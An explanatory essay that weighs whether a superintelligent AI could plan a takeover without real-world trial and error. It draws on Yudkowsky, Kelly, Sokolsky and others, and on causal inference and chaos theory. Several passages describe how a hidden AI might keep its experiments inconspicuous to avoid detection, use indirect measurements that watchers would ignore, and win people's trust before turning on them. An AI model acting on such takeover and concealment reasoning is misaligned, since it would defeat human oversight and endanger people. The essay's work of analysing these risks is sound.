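# Can an AI plan its way to power without real-world trial and error?

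## The claim of success on the first attempt, and the objection to it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's wishes. Writers who think this is possible usually have a *superintelligence* in mind, meaning a system that reasons, plans and invents far better than any human. Some argue that a superintelligence could plan a takeover internally, with little or no practice, and succeed on its first attempt. Critics answer that learning to handle an unfamiliar organism, machine or society takes trial and error as well as thought. Most early attempts fail, they say, and people who saw an AI trying and failing to gain power would switch it off. If the critics are right, humanity can expect failed or half-finished attempts to warn it of the danger, but it may get no warning if they are wrong.

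A *first real attempt* is the first action that openly contests human control, where failure is likely to bring shutdown or strong countermeasures. Earlier actions do not count, so a system that has spent years running laboratories and negotiating contracts has made thousands of attempts at those jobs but no first real attempt. *Trial and error* means learning what works by acting on the real system, seeing the result and adjusting. The alternative is to plan with a *world model*, an internal representation used to predict the results of actions. A chess player who pictures the board three moves ahead is using one. *Internal simulation* means running such a model forward to compare plans without acting.

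*Exposure* is the chance that an action reveals the actor's aim or capabilities to people who could stop it. The risk accumulates over repeated trials. Suppose each trial carried an independent 1 per cent chance of giving the actor away. The actor would have about a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden through ten trials, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying hidden through a thousand. The 1 per cent is invented, and real trials are not independent, since one alarm makes everybody more watchful during the next. Still, this accumulation of risk is why the number of trials matters so much here, often more than the time they take.

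### The claim

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a takeover in stages. The AI settles on a plan that should work however events turn out. It prepares covertly while humans could still stop it, and drops the secrecy only when it is strong enough not to need it. This sequence leaves room for trial and error, and the covert stage could involve a great deal of it as long as nobody recognises what the trials are for.

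Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took a harder line in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across a wide range of mental tasks. He argues that minds much smarter than ours would need less evidence to reach the same conclusions. In principle, each bit of information that a reasoner could not already predict can eliminate at most half of the reasoner's probability across rival hypotheses. At best, twenty such bits could therefore single out one hypothesis among about a million equally likely ones. A single photograph holds far more than twenty bits, though only those that bear on the question help to narrow the hypotheses.

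Yudkowsky's example is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after a day or so of playing against itself. AlphaZero did learn by extensive trial and error, but it could do so in private because the rules of Go are short and complete, so a simulated game is a real game. His main illustration is a scenario in a much less tidy domain, in which a system with little more than an internet connection uses commercial biotechnology to gain overwhelming physical power before anyone knows a conflict has begun.

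On exposure Yudkowsky agrees with the critics. Discussing a huge physical task, the destruction of all the world's AI chips, he remarks that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at it "because people will notice". He draws a different conclusion from this than they do. A system able to do such a thing at all, he argues, must carry skill over from cheap and safe training tasks to an expensive task it has never practised. The argument is conditional. It describes what a system capable of such feats would be like, and leaves open whether skill ever carries over that far. (His phrase "first critical try" refers to something else, humanity's own single chance to give a dangerously capable AI acceptable goals.)

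Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, give a longer and more careful version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its sixth chapter, *We'd Lose*, discusses whether a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. Kraus (2025), in a review of the book titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes its answer for biochemistry. The system would use computer simulations, extract all it could from existing observations, "overengineer its technology to work regardless of any lingering uncertainty", and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories and tools. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a few experiments, with the early ones speeding up the rest.

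*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to the book, concedes that faster thought does not speed up everything in proportion. It compares waiting for experimental results to the hour spent in the shop on a three-hour shopping trip, where the other two hours are travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip becomes only two and a half times faster, and no car could make it more than three times faster.

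Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that thought can shorten that hour too. A planner may find the answer in old observations, or think of a quicker test that is about as reliable. It can run many crude tests side by side, or combine several questions in one experiment, though the results are then harder to untangle. It can also skip the test and build a device that works under any of its ten best guesses about how the world is.

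Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical case is general relativity. They argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers first tested Einstein's theory on new data, because the theory already accounted for a movement in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. They add that engineers later programmed the GPS satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not, and so could have launched them without knowing which theory was right. But relativity is a favourable case, because one law covers every planet and every clock, and generations of astronomers had already recorded the orbits. A plan to take power would also depend on local facts that can't be derived from such a law, such as whether a particular company's security staff read their logs on Sundays.

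Yudkowsky and Soares draw opposite lessons from space probes. In the supplement, they use probes to show that engineers who can't try repeatedly think harder and get more right beforehand. In the book, as Kraus reports, they use probes to help explain why it is so hard to give an AI the goals its makers intend, because defects often appear only after launch. A superintelligence with an untested plan would face hidden defects too. To keep both lessons, Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on the difference in ability between human engineers and a superintelligence, which is one of the things the critics dispute.

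### Thinkism and the reply to it

The objection is older than any of these works. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued against an early version of the same biotechnology scenario. The scenario was circulating at the time among people who expected a "Singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence followed by equally rapid technical progress. Kelly grants that machines smarter than humans are probably possible, but he thinks the scenario rests on confusing intelligence with work. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that problems can be solved just by thinking about them smartly enough.

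Kelly argues that no intelligence could discover how cells age by reading the entire scientific literature, because the literature doesn't contain the necessary data. He says that physicists vastly smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that past experiments on nuclear fission are not enough to build a working fusion reactor. He also doesn't accept that simulation solves the problem, because somebody has to check the simulated cell against a real one, and that check can go no faster than the real cell's metabolism.

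Kelly's argument is about the speed of discovery. He expects AI to accelerate science considerably and denies only that results would arrive in the first hours or months. He does not consider an AI with something to hide. Later writers added the other half of the objection, about the risk of exposure.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, splits his argument into the question of how much evidence a given mind needs to reach a given conclusion and the question of whether experiments can run faster than people are used to. On the first question, it gives cases in which people had everything they needed but failed to put it together. The Greeks and Romans had the technology for a hot-air balloon, yet the first historic flight came in 1783. The reply also cites a study in which half the respondents recognised Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits.

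That last example is weaker evidence than it seems. The respondents already remembered Napoleon's portraits in detail, so they needed the 168 bits only to distinguish him from other familiar faces. Someone who had never seen his likeness could not have drawn him from those pixels. A little new data can be very informative when combined with a lot of old data, but whether this helps a particular plan depends on whether the old data cover what the planner needs to know.

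*Think Twice* lists four ways to learn faster from experiments: running them faster, running them more efficiently, running them in parallel, and choosing the most useful ones. In drug research, one robotic system already tests 1,536 compounds in parallel. The reply suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn, but it gives no measurement to support that ratio.

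These improvements differ greatly in value to an actor with a secret. A warehouse of screening robots finishes a thousand experiments sooner, but it doesn't reduce their number, and the warehouse itself could attract attention. Choosing experiments better does reduce the number. At the hypothetical 1 per cent risk of discovery per trial, going from a thousand trials to ten would make discovery unlikely instead of nearly certain.

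*Think Twice* also concedes that understanding metabolism requires "experimentation, trial and error" and that models need physical verification. Kelly and his critic therefore agree that experiments are necessary but disagree about how many are needed and how fast they can be run. The answer surely varies by field. In response to the essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and AI risk, one commenter named particle accelerators, weather forecasting and stock-market crashes as areas where extra intelligence helps less than elsewhere.

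### The thirty-year estimate

Nikita Sokolsky made the most direct attack on Yudkowsky's scenario a week after it was published, in *Contra EY: Can AGI destroy us without trial & error?* (2022). Sokolsky pointed to an unstated assumption that the AI would design new technology from existing human data and make it work without the many failures that human inventors go through.

Sokolsky reasons from human history, since humans are the only general intelligence available for comparison. People have sometimes built things very quickly. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet in 143 days, and Moderna had a first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But these projects stood on decades of earlier work. For technologies with little behind them Sokolsky finds much longer periods:

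| Technology | Interval measured | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Start of the Wright brothers' work to mass manufacture | 27 |
| Submarine | Proof of concept to sinking a warship | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's relativity paper to Hiroshima | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | First synthesis to mass manufacture | 36 |
| LED | Experimental device to commercial lighting | at least 30 |
| Digital photography | Development until it overtook film on cost and quality | about 30 |

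His next premise is that an AI would depend on humans for its physical research, so their working speed would limit it however fast it thought. He adds that research gets harder as a field matures, citing Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, who found that keeping up the growth in chip density took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. He also argues that an AI that cared about its own survival could not risk moving early, because it would need a whole industrial supply chain to survive afterwards and because a failed attempt would turn people against every machine able to run it. Sokolsky therefore predicts at least 30 years of effort before an AI could rely on robots for its supplies.

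The histories are weak evidence for the estimate. Calendar time includes the trials, the work between them, and long periods when nobody was interested, nobody would pay, or the right materials did not exist. Only the number of trials and what the inventor learned from each are relevant to how much had to be learned from the world. Several of Sokolsky's intervals also continue well past the invention. Twenty-three of the aeroplane's twenty-seven years fall between a machine that flew and one that factories produced in quantity, and the period for digital photography ends when it overtook film in the market. The bomb's forty years begin with a physics paper, whereas *Think Twice* counts nuclear weapons among the products of six years of wartime research. A commenter on Sokolsky's post similarly objects that for long periods nobody was under pressure to improve submarines.

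The thirty-year span does not show whether the inventors needed thousands of experiments or whether ten would have been enough. Settling the dispute requires a count of informative trials, and neither Sokolsky nor *Think Twice* gives one.

Part of the post's argument still holds. Sokolsky quotes another commenter, anonymousaisafety, who says that no real factory runs entirely without people, that switching to a new product takes physical adjustments, and that a computer chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw material to finished part. These delays come from building things and have little to do with learning, so an actor that already knew everything would still face them, and would need human labour or human-made goods in the meantime. This is a version of Kelly's distinction between intelligence and work that better inference does not undermine.

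Sokolsky does not conclude that humanity is safe. He forecasts that AGI will appear around 2040, spend decades persuading people to let it take over supply chains and run complex experiments for their supposed benefit, and kill them once it no longer needs them. During those decades the AGI learns through extensive trial and error, which doesn't reveal its intentions because the people watching have approved the experiments.

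### Three claims that often run together

The claim that an AI could succeed without trial and error can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The strongest version of the claim is that the actor needs no experiments, because existing data and internal simulation are enough. Kelly's essay argues against this position, and *AGI Ruin* comes closest to holding it. To refute it, a critic must show that every workable plan depends on facts that lie beyond existing data. Showing that some important facts do is not enough, because a planner whose world model is accurate only in some areas can choose a plan that stays within them. A commenter on Sokolsky's post argues similarly about AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, that a designer could avoid the proteins whose shapes are hard to predict.

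In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the more modest claim that the actor needs some experiments, but so few, or such inconspicuous ones, that nobody recognises them in time. Whether this is true depends on how many trials a design of that difficulty takes and how likely the people responsible are to notice each one. Humans can partly control the second factor. Kraus suggests having cheap language models continuously review an AI's outputs, memories and emails, and asks for tighter security at biological laboratories. Such measures make each trial more likely to be noticed, which reduces the number an actor can run without being caught.

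Sokolsky's own forecast rests on a third claim, that ordinary authorised work supplies enough experience. A system that people employ to run laboratories, write software and manage logistics gets thousands of trials with full feedback, and has no reason to hide them. The argument that trials would expose the system has very little force here, because these trials show competence that its employers wanted. But authorised work may not teach everything a hostile plan requires, since no employer gives a system the task of defeating that employer. How much of such a plan would consist of familiar jobs put to a new use is an empirical question that depends on what people delegate.

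### What an experiment supplies

Experiments also offer several different kinds of gain. One is knowledge of general laws, which hold for every system of a kind. The case for relying on thought is strongest here, as relativity shows, because old observations made for other purposes can bear on a law that applies everywhere. Kelly's collider example shows the limit of this approach. If two candidate laws agree on everything anyone has observed and differ only at energies nobody has reached, even a very clever reasoner cannot choose between them with confidence.

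An experiment can also supply particular facts about one system, such as the impurities in a batch of material, the wiring of a building, or which official would hesitate before signing an order. General laws do not determine these facts, but a planner can often learn them without an experiment, by reading a document, looking through a camera or asking somebody, which may involve little exposure. Kelly's ageing cell falls between general laws and particular facts. Ordinary chemistry governs the cell, but evolutionary history determined which of its many reactions matter, and someone has to examine cells to find out which ones do.

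Finally, a trial can check that a design works. A designer may know the laws and the particulars and still make a mistake in combining them, or leave out something nobody thought to list. The 45 days for Moderna's vaccine cover its design and first manufacture, but not the clinical trials that had to establish whether it protected anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares propose over-engineering as a substitute for such checks, and the two GPS clocks are an example with a single yes-or-no question. Ten independent questions with two possible answers each give 1,024 combinations, and a design that must succeed in all of them may be far heavier, slower or more conspicuous than one built for the true combination, if such a design is possible at all. Over-engineering also protects only against possibilities the designer has foreseen, apart from any general safety margin it adds.

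A takeover plan is especially hard to test without trying it, because its success depends partly on how people respond, and those people do not yet know that they are in a contest. An AI can learn from authorised work how they behave on ordinary days, and records of past emergencies can give it some idea of how they behave under threat. But it could not observe how they respond to this particular AI, once they know what it is doing, until the first real attempt.

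## What can be worked out from existing data

A planner that avoids experiments has to rely on observations it already has. Yudkowsky argues that these could be enough, based on information theory, which limits what any reasoner can learn from data. The limit is so high that it rules out very little. Most of the dispute is about whether the available observations contain information about what the planner needs to know.

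### Counting evidence in bits

Information theory measures the information in an observation by how improbable the observation was. An outcome that a reasoner expected with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. Yudkowsky's essay *How Much Evidence Does It Take* gives the example of an outcome with probability 1/8, which carries three bits. If every hypothesis under consideration makes a definite prediction, seeing that outcome eliminates the hypotheses that predicted something else, which together held 7/8 of the probability. That leaves 1/8, the same as halving the original probability three times.

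A single yes-or-no answer can occasionally eliminate much more than half of the possibilities. If a reasoner gives "yes" a 1 per cent chance, a "yes" carries about 6.6 bits of information. But the answer will usually be "no", which carries about 0.01 bits, so the average is only 0.08. The average is highest, at one bit, when the two answers are equally likely. A reasoner can therefore expect at most one halving per binary digit.

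The *likelihood ratio* of two hypotheses is the probability of an observation under one divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Read the Sequences, a website of Yudkowsky's essays, gives the example of a lottery with about 131 million possible tickets. If a ticket passes fourteen independent tests, each four times as likely to pass a winning ticket as a losing one, the results supply 28 bits of evidence, and the odds that the ticket is the winner are about two to one.

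Another essay at Read the Sequences uses the same arithmetic to defend Einstein's confidence in general relativity before anyone had tested it on new data. Picking the right theory out of 100 million candidates takes about 27 bits, so someone who has found the right one probably already has most of the necessary evidence. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies adds that the date of an observation doesn't affect how strongly it supports a theory. It argues that scientists discount predictions of facts they already knew to guard against hindsight bias and cheating, and that an ideal reasoner would not need this precaution. The precaution is useful because anyone who tries enough theories on the same old data will find one that fits by luck. An ideal reasoner would avoid this problem by giving each of those theories a suitably low probability at the start.

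A reasoner can have plenty of data and still learn nothing about a particular question. If an observation is equally probable under two hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change, however surprising the observation is.

### The alien message and the falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how far people fall short of the theoretical limit on what can be inferred from data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern aimed at Earth, at about one bit per second. The message ends after a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits. Scientists spend years on it and arrive at two main theories, one of which is that it shows objects in an unfamiliar five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years later and supports that theory over the other. The third forces a major revision, but the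 fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

The senders are slow, not very intelligent beings who are running the scientists' universe as a simulation. Humanity studies their psychology, persuades them to give it internet access and reads their physics papers. It then pays an unsuspecting stranger to mix some vials that came in the post, which produces the first in a series of increasingly capable nanomachines. All this takes three of the senders' days, and they never suspect anything.

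Humanity plays the part of the AI here. It wins by using more than the pictures, since it also talks with the senders and learns more from their published experiments than they did. By the fourth picture, more data of the same kind adds very little.

In the story's moral, Yudkowsky makes a more extreme claim: a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one. A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined this claim in *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023). On titotal's reading, the claim requires that three frames put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the list of hypotheses, and that one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass make general relativity fairly probable. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky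 wrote, because a reasoner can consider a hypothesis it thinks very unlikely. But titotal is asking whether the frames give the reasoner knowledge it can use, which a planner needs.

titotal agrees that the first few frames could reveal a good deal. If the apple has turned slightly between two frames, a reasoner could infer that it is a solid, three-dimensional object, and a third frame could show that it is speeding up. Later frames mostly repeat earlier ones. *That Alien Message* concedes that a redundant message holds no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about it.

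At first sight, falling apples don't appear to support Newton's law, which implies that two apples falling side by side should drift together because every mass attracts every other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton. titotal's figure for the resulting acceleration is about ten times too small, but correcting it doesn't change the argument. With the corrected figure, each apple would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze would push on it several billion times harder than the other apple pulls. To measure such an attraction, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

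The webcam does capture objects accelerating downwards at the same rate. This fits Newton's law if an enormous mass lies out of view, but it also fits a camera on a steadily accelerating spaceship, a ground that exerts a constant force on everything, or an attraction that depends on some unseen property like electric charge. Even a reasoner who guessed that masses attract could not tell from the frames how the force changes with distance. At the end, titotal reveals that the post's pictures of the apple and the grass are computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

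So those two pictures could not have revealed the laws behind them, but a real photograph might contain clues that a rendered one lacks. Shadows and refraction carry information about light, and studying light is another way to arrive at relativity. A defender of Yudkowsky could also argue that a reasoner that prefers short descriptions might reach the fundamental laws early, because those laws are short when written down. But the reasoner must also describe everything between the laws and the pixels, including a planet, an apple and a camera. A false law that requires less of this extra detail can give a shorter description overall.

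As titotal acknowledges, no real AI would have so little to go on. One trained on the internet has already read about general relativity. The apple example illustrates a general condition that observations have to suit the question. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a response by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of a person with three siblings who mentions only that the first is male and the second female. No intelligence can work out the third sibling's sex from that. The response calls the most anyone could conclude from given data its "maximum inference", and argues that real systems will fall well short of it because inference takes many steps. A system can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it got elsewhere, which would help an AI trained on much of humanity's writing far more than the newborn mind in front of the webcam.

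Readers of LessWrong have tried a small version of the alien puzzle. An organiser posted an unexplained binary file and gave them two weeks to work out how it had been made. *Alien Message Contest Solution* reports that they did it in two days. The organiser took this as evidence for the power of intelligence but thought the puzzle too easy, partly because the file contained the program's entire run, whereas real data are usually a few measurements from a much larger system. A follow-up, *Challenge*, used a program of similar length that its author expected nobody to find. Short laws can evidently produce data from which they are very hard to recover. The first organiser notes that the task would be nearly impossible if the data came from a cryptographic random-number generator.

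### Knowing the structure of a task

The apple dispute is about discovering laws. In *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* (2023), Thane Ruthenis makes a related argument about skill, which is that practice is not the only way for an agent to become good at something. He defines a heuristic as a recorded correlation between taking a certain action in a certain environment and achieving a certain goal. The environment and the goal determine which actions tend to succeed, so an agent that already knows its goal and how the environment works could compute the heuristic, and practice would give it no further information.

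Ruthenis argues that somebody who had forgotten noughts and crosses and heard the rules again would see at once that the centre is a good opening square, without playing random games to find out. He thinks people overrate practice because it is usually the easiest way to learn how an environment works, and because trained habits run faster than deliberate reasoning. He also points out that people have some success in fields where they can't learn by failing because failure is lethal. He concludes that a superintelligence would be much better at deliberate reasoning and could succeed at social manipulation or nanotechnology on its first try.

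A commenter on the same page objects that Ruthenis has assumed what is in dispute. People who stress experience think it is necessary for learning how the environment works, and his argument starts after that learning is done. The commenter also asks for one major engineering breakthrough achieved without practical trials, and the post does not include one.

Another commenter gives the example of a pinball machine that nobody has measured, with slight irregularities in its surface and unevenly worn bumpers. A player who has only a photograph cannot reach expert level on the first game, however intelligent, because the photograph doesn't show these details and small errors in predicting the ball grow with every bounce. But the commenter thinks the player could learn the details without playing thousands of games, by filming a ball as it rolls across the table from several directions, striking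 the bumpers at various angles, or scanning the surface.

Ruthenis accepts that he should have discussed environments whose workings are hidden. He answers that the necessary measurements need not resemble the final task. Engineers could in principle build a working rocket on the first attempt after only small experiments on materials and combustion, without testing a rocket. They seldom work this way because it costs too much. He adds that practice is useful only for what it reveals about the environment, so an agent that gets the same information from sensors doesn't need practice.

 

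Indirect measurements can make a plan harder to detect, because they can look quite different from it. Someone watching for an AI practising an attack may ignore one that is surveying a building's wiring. But an indirect measurement is still an action in the world, and it helps only if the planner knows which hidden facts to look for.

### When the records cannot decide

A fact is *identifiable* if the available data could settle it, given unlimited thought. The sex of the third sibling is not identifiable from the statement about the other two. Cause and effect can also be unidentifiable, even when there is plenty of data, as the example of an invented machine can show.

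The machine has a valve and a pump. Its records show that the two are always on together or off together, each half the time. In one model, opening the valve starts the pump. In the other, a hidden timer operates both, and the valve has no effect on the pump.

| | Valve starts pump | Hidden timer operates both |
|---|---|---|
| Records with both on | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Records with both off | 1/2 | 1/2 |
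| Records with only one on | 0 | 0 |
| Pump runs when somebody opens the valve by hand | Always | Half the time |

Under either model, any particular sequence of *n* such records has probability (1/2)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, so even a million records provide no evidence for choosing between the models, however long a reasoner thinks about them. A reasoner may prefer one model because it is simpler, but that preference does not come from the records.

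Opening the valve by hand can distinguish the two models, which even a million passive observations cannot do. If the pump stays off even once, the first model is wrong. If the pump runs in all ten of ten trials at unrelated times, the odds shift by a factor of 1,024 in favour of the first model.

*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) calls such models observationally but not interventionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same predictions for the undisturbed system but different predictions for what happens when someone changes it. Judea Pearl, a founder of the modern theory of causation, makes the general point in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that passive observations alone do not reveal the effects of interventions, however big the dataset.

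A more powerful learner faces the same limit. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that a neural network can be flexible enough to represent the true system perfectly, match all the passive data, and still predict the effects of interventions wrongly. Matching the passive data guarantees correct predictions about all interventions only in systems that are, in a precise mathematical sense, vanishingly rare. But a planner may need to know the effect of only one action, and the paper gives an algorithm that decides whether that effect can be worked out from the data and assumptions about which variables can influence which.

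Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits in which the ink colour varied with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, however, the networks' answers differed from labels based on shape 26 per cent of the time. More images of the original kind would not have exposed the fault, because colour and size always varied together in them.

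Khanzadeh and colleagues then chose edits on which the surviving explanations disagreed, and discarded each explanation that the result contradicted. They needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish how a network would respond to every permitted edit. They also prove that if each test has two possible results, separating *C* groups of explanations that predict different responses takes at least log₂ *C* tests in the worst case, so separating a thousand groups takes at least ten. These results support the idea that a clever experimenter needs few trials, though in a setting where edits took almost no effort and the researchers could list the candidate explanations in advance.

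The guarantee also fails if the true explanation is missing from that list. In some networks, the computation bypassed a component that every candidate explanation relied on, and the procedure could then certify a wrong answer without warning. Twenty random checks exposed 69 per cent of these false certificates. A planner that has chosen its experiments efficiently may therefore still need some less efficient ones to find out whether it has overlooked the true explanation.

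### What can take the place of a new experiment

Background theory can settle some of these questions. If the planner has a wiring diagram that rules out a hidden timer, and knows that the pump cannot operate the valve, the ordinary records are enough to show that the valve starts the pump. Xia and colleagues' assumptions about possible influences rule out other explanations in the same way. But for a particular machine, such assumptions usually depend on somebody having built, inspected or tested it.

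Accidents can also provide the missing intervention. Suppose an electrical fault once opened the valve while the timer was off. A record of what the pump did next would let the planner tell the two models apart, as long as it knew that the fault had nothing to do with the timer. Researchers call such an event a *natural experiment*. The planner can learn from one without exposing itself, but it cannot arrange for one to happen where it is needed.

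The largest substitute for real-world trial and error is probably the record of experiments that people have already done. Pearl's limit applies to passive observation, but the human writing an AI is trained on also includes clinical trials, engineering tests and repair logs, which describe what happened after someone intervened. These records are strongest on questions that many people had reason to ask. They are weaker on the peculiarities of one private building, and they cannot cover circumstances that have never arisen.

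Old records can also teach an AI how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents only to imitate experts who experimented first and then pursued a goal. The agents could then discover and use causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Training had taught them a method for finding such links, but they still had to intervene after training to use it.

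### AlphaFold

Ruthenis's best example of neglected information in old data is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In his replies to *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, he argues that existing datasets must have narrowed the answer to almost one possibility, since AlphaFold largely solved the problem with them. So the shapes of many proteins could be worked out from data that people already had, even though human scientists had not managed to do it.

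Those data were expensive. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough in 2020, mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have measured and contributed since 1971. By 2020 it held well over 100,000. At a commonly quoted cost of about $100,000 each, 100,000 structures represent $10 billion of laboratory work. AlphaFold 2 also compares related protein sequences from many species, which are in effect the results of a natural experiment as old as proteins. When two parts of a chain touch, a mutation in one often accompanies a compensating mutation in the other, so the sequences contain evidence of the protein's shape.

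AlphaFold 2 is most accurate on stable, folded proteins with many known relatives. It is much less informative about flexible regions, proteins that switch between several shapes, and the effects of a single mutation. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 extended the method to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules. In 2025, researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released Boltz-2, which also estimates how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. They trained it on laboratory measurements of binding strength to add that ability. Such programs are still less reliable on combinations of molecules that differ greatly from their training examples.

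Ruthenis expects designing nanotechnology to be like predicting how proteins fold, in that existing data already determine the answer or nearly do, though he calls this an informal judgement. AlphaFold only partly supports this view, because it learned from a vast set of solved examples of the task it performs. No comparable archive exists for artificial molecular machines, because people have built so few. A designer would have to rely more on the laws of physics. The laws that govern ordinary molecules are already known, and Ruthenis is right that they are far simpler than the details of any one pinball table. The hard part would then be calculating what they imply for a structure of many thousands of atoms.

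## How far simulation can predict

A planner may know the laws that govern a system and still be unable to predict the system's behavior. Some systems magnify tiny errors in the starting measurements until the forecast is useless. For others, the calculation would take too long to finish. More intelligence helps only a little with the first problem, and it helps with the second only if a good shortcut exists.

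### Errors that grow

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose a planner measures the starting state with an error δ, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. If the error after time *t* is δ multiplied by *e* to the power λ*t*, it reaches Δ when

*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

This time is the *prediction horizon*. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the rate at which errors grow, and an error becomes about 2.7 times larger in a time of 1/λ. The natural logarithm, ln, rises very slowly, so even large improvements in measurement extend the horizon only modestly. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely extends it by about 6.9/λ, since ln 1,000 is about 6.9.

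In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger calculated how quickly small errors grow in an idealised game of pinball. Three round bumpers, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres from the others, sit on a flat, frictionless board, and the ball moves at a constant speed. Because the bumpers are curved, two balls that hit one at slightly different points leave at different angles and drift apart on the way to the next. The gap between their paths grows at least fivefold with each bounce, so an error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than a bumper's radius, so a ball that should have hit the centre of a bumper could miss it.

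Heninger's conclusion that no intelligence could predict the ball's path any further is too strict. It rests on the claim that nobody can position a ball more precisely than the width of an atom. By a rough calculation, the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics would allow about ten million times more precision for an 80-gram ball. But even if the bumpers were smooth and still enough for this to matter, the extra precision would add only ten bounces.

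Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue more generally, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, that some tasks have a low limit on performance that no amount of intelligence can raise. AI Impacts contrasts pinball with noughts and crosses, which people already play perfectly, and with chess, which computers play far better than the best humans. An AI's advantage over people therefore depends on which of these games its plan resembles.

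### What better weather forecasts have gained

Weather is a good test of these ideas because forecasters have decades of records to compare with their predictions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) put the range of useful day-to-day forecasts at about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* To find out how much further forecasts could go, they ran a leading model many times from starting conditions that differed by only a tenth of the real uncertainty. They assumed that the model was perfect.

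In one case, the runs of a weather simulation no longer agreed at all after 15 days. One run predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States, but northern Europe had a severe cold spell. Zhang and colleagues estimate that starting measurements ten times better than today's would extend useful forecasts by up to five days.

If the horizon formula held exactly, each further tenfold improvement would add another five days. But Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* recounts the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's 1969 argument that in some flows with many scales of motion, possibly including the atmosphere, the horizon stays finite however small the starting error is. This is because errors grow faster in small eddies than in large ones. Suppose an error takes a day to spread from one size of eddy to the next size up, half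 a day at the size below, a quarter of a day below that, and so on. The total can never exceed two days, however small the eddy where the error starts. Selz and Craig report in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that in physics-based models of the atmosphere, tiny disturbances affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

Machine learning has improved forecasts within this range. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing machine-learned forecasts in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, these forecasts had errors 5 to 15 per cent lower than those of its physics-based model for most variables up to 15 days ahead. For rain, they gave up to one extra day of warning. Forecasting the third and fourth weeks remained very difficult. In May 2026 ECMWF introduced a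 new version of its machine-learned *ensemble*, a set of forecasts with slight variations, which still has a range of 15 days (ECMWF, 2026). The model learned from a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022, and then from more recent data.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues argue that these models forecast well because their training data leave out small, fast motions. The models learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems without reproducing the errors that grow from them. When the researchers compared versions of one model, Pangu-Weather, the version that advances the forecast in 24-hour steps was useful up to 9.3 days ahead, compared with only 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps.

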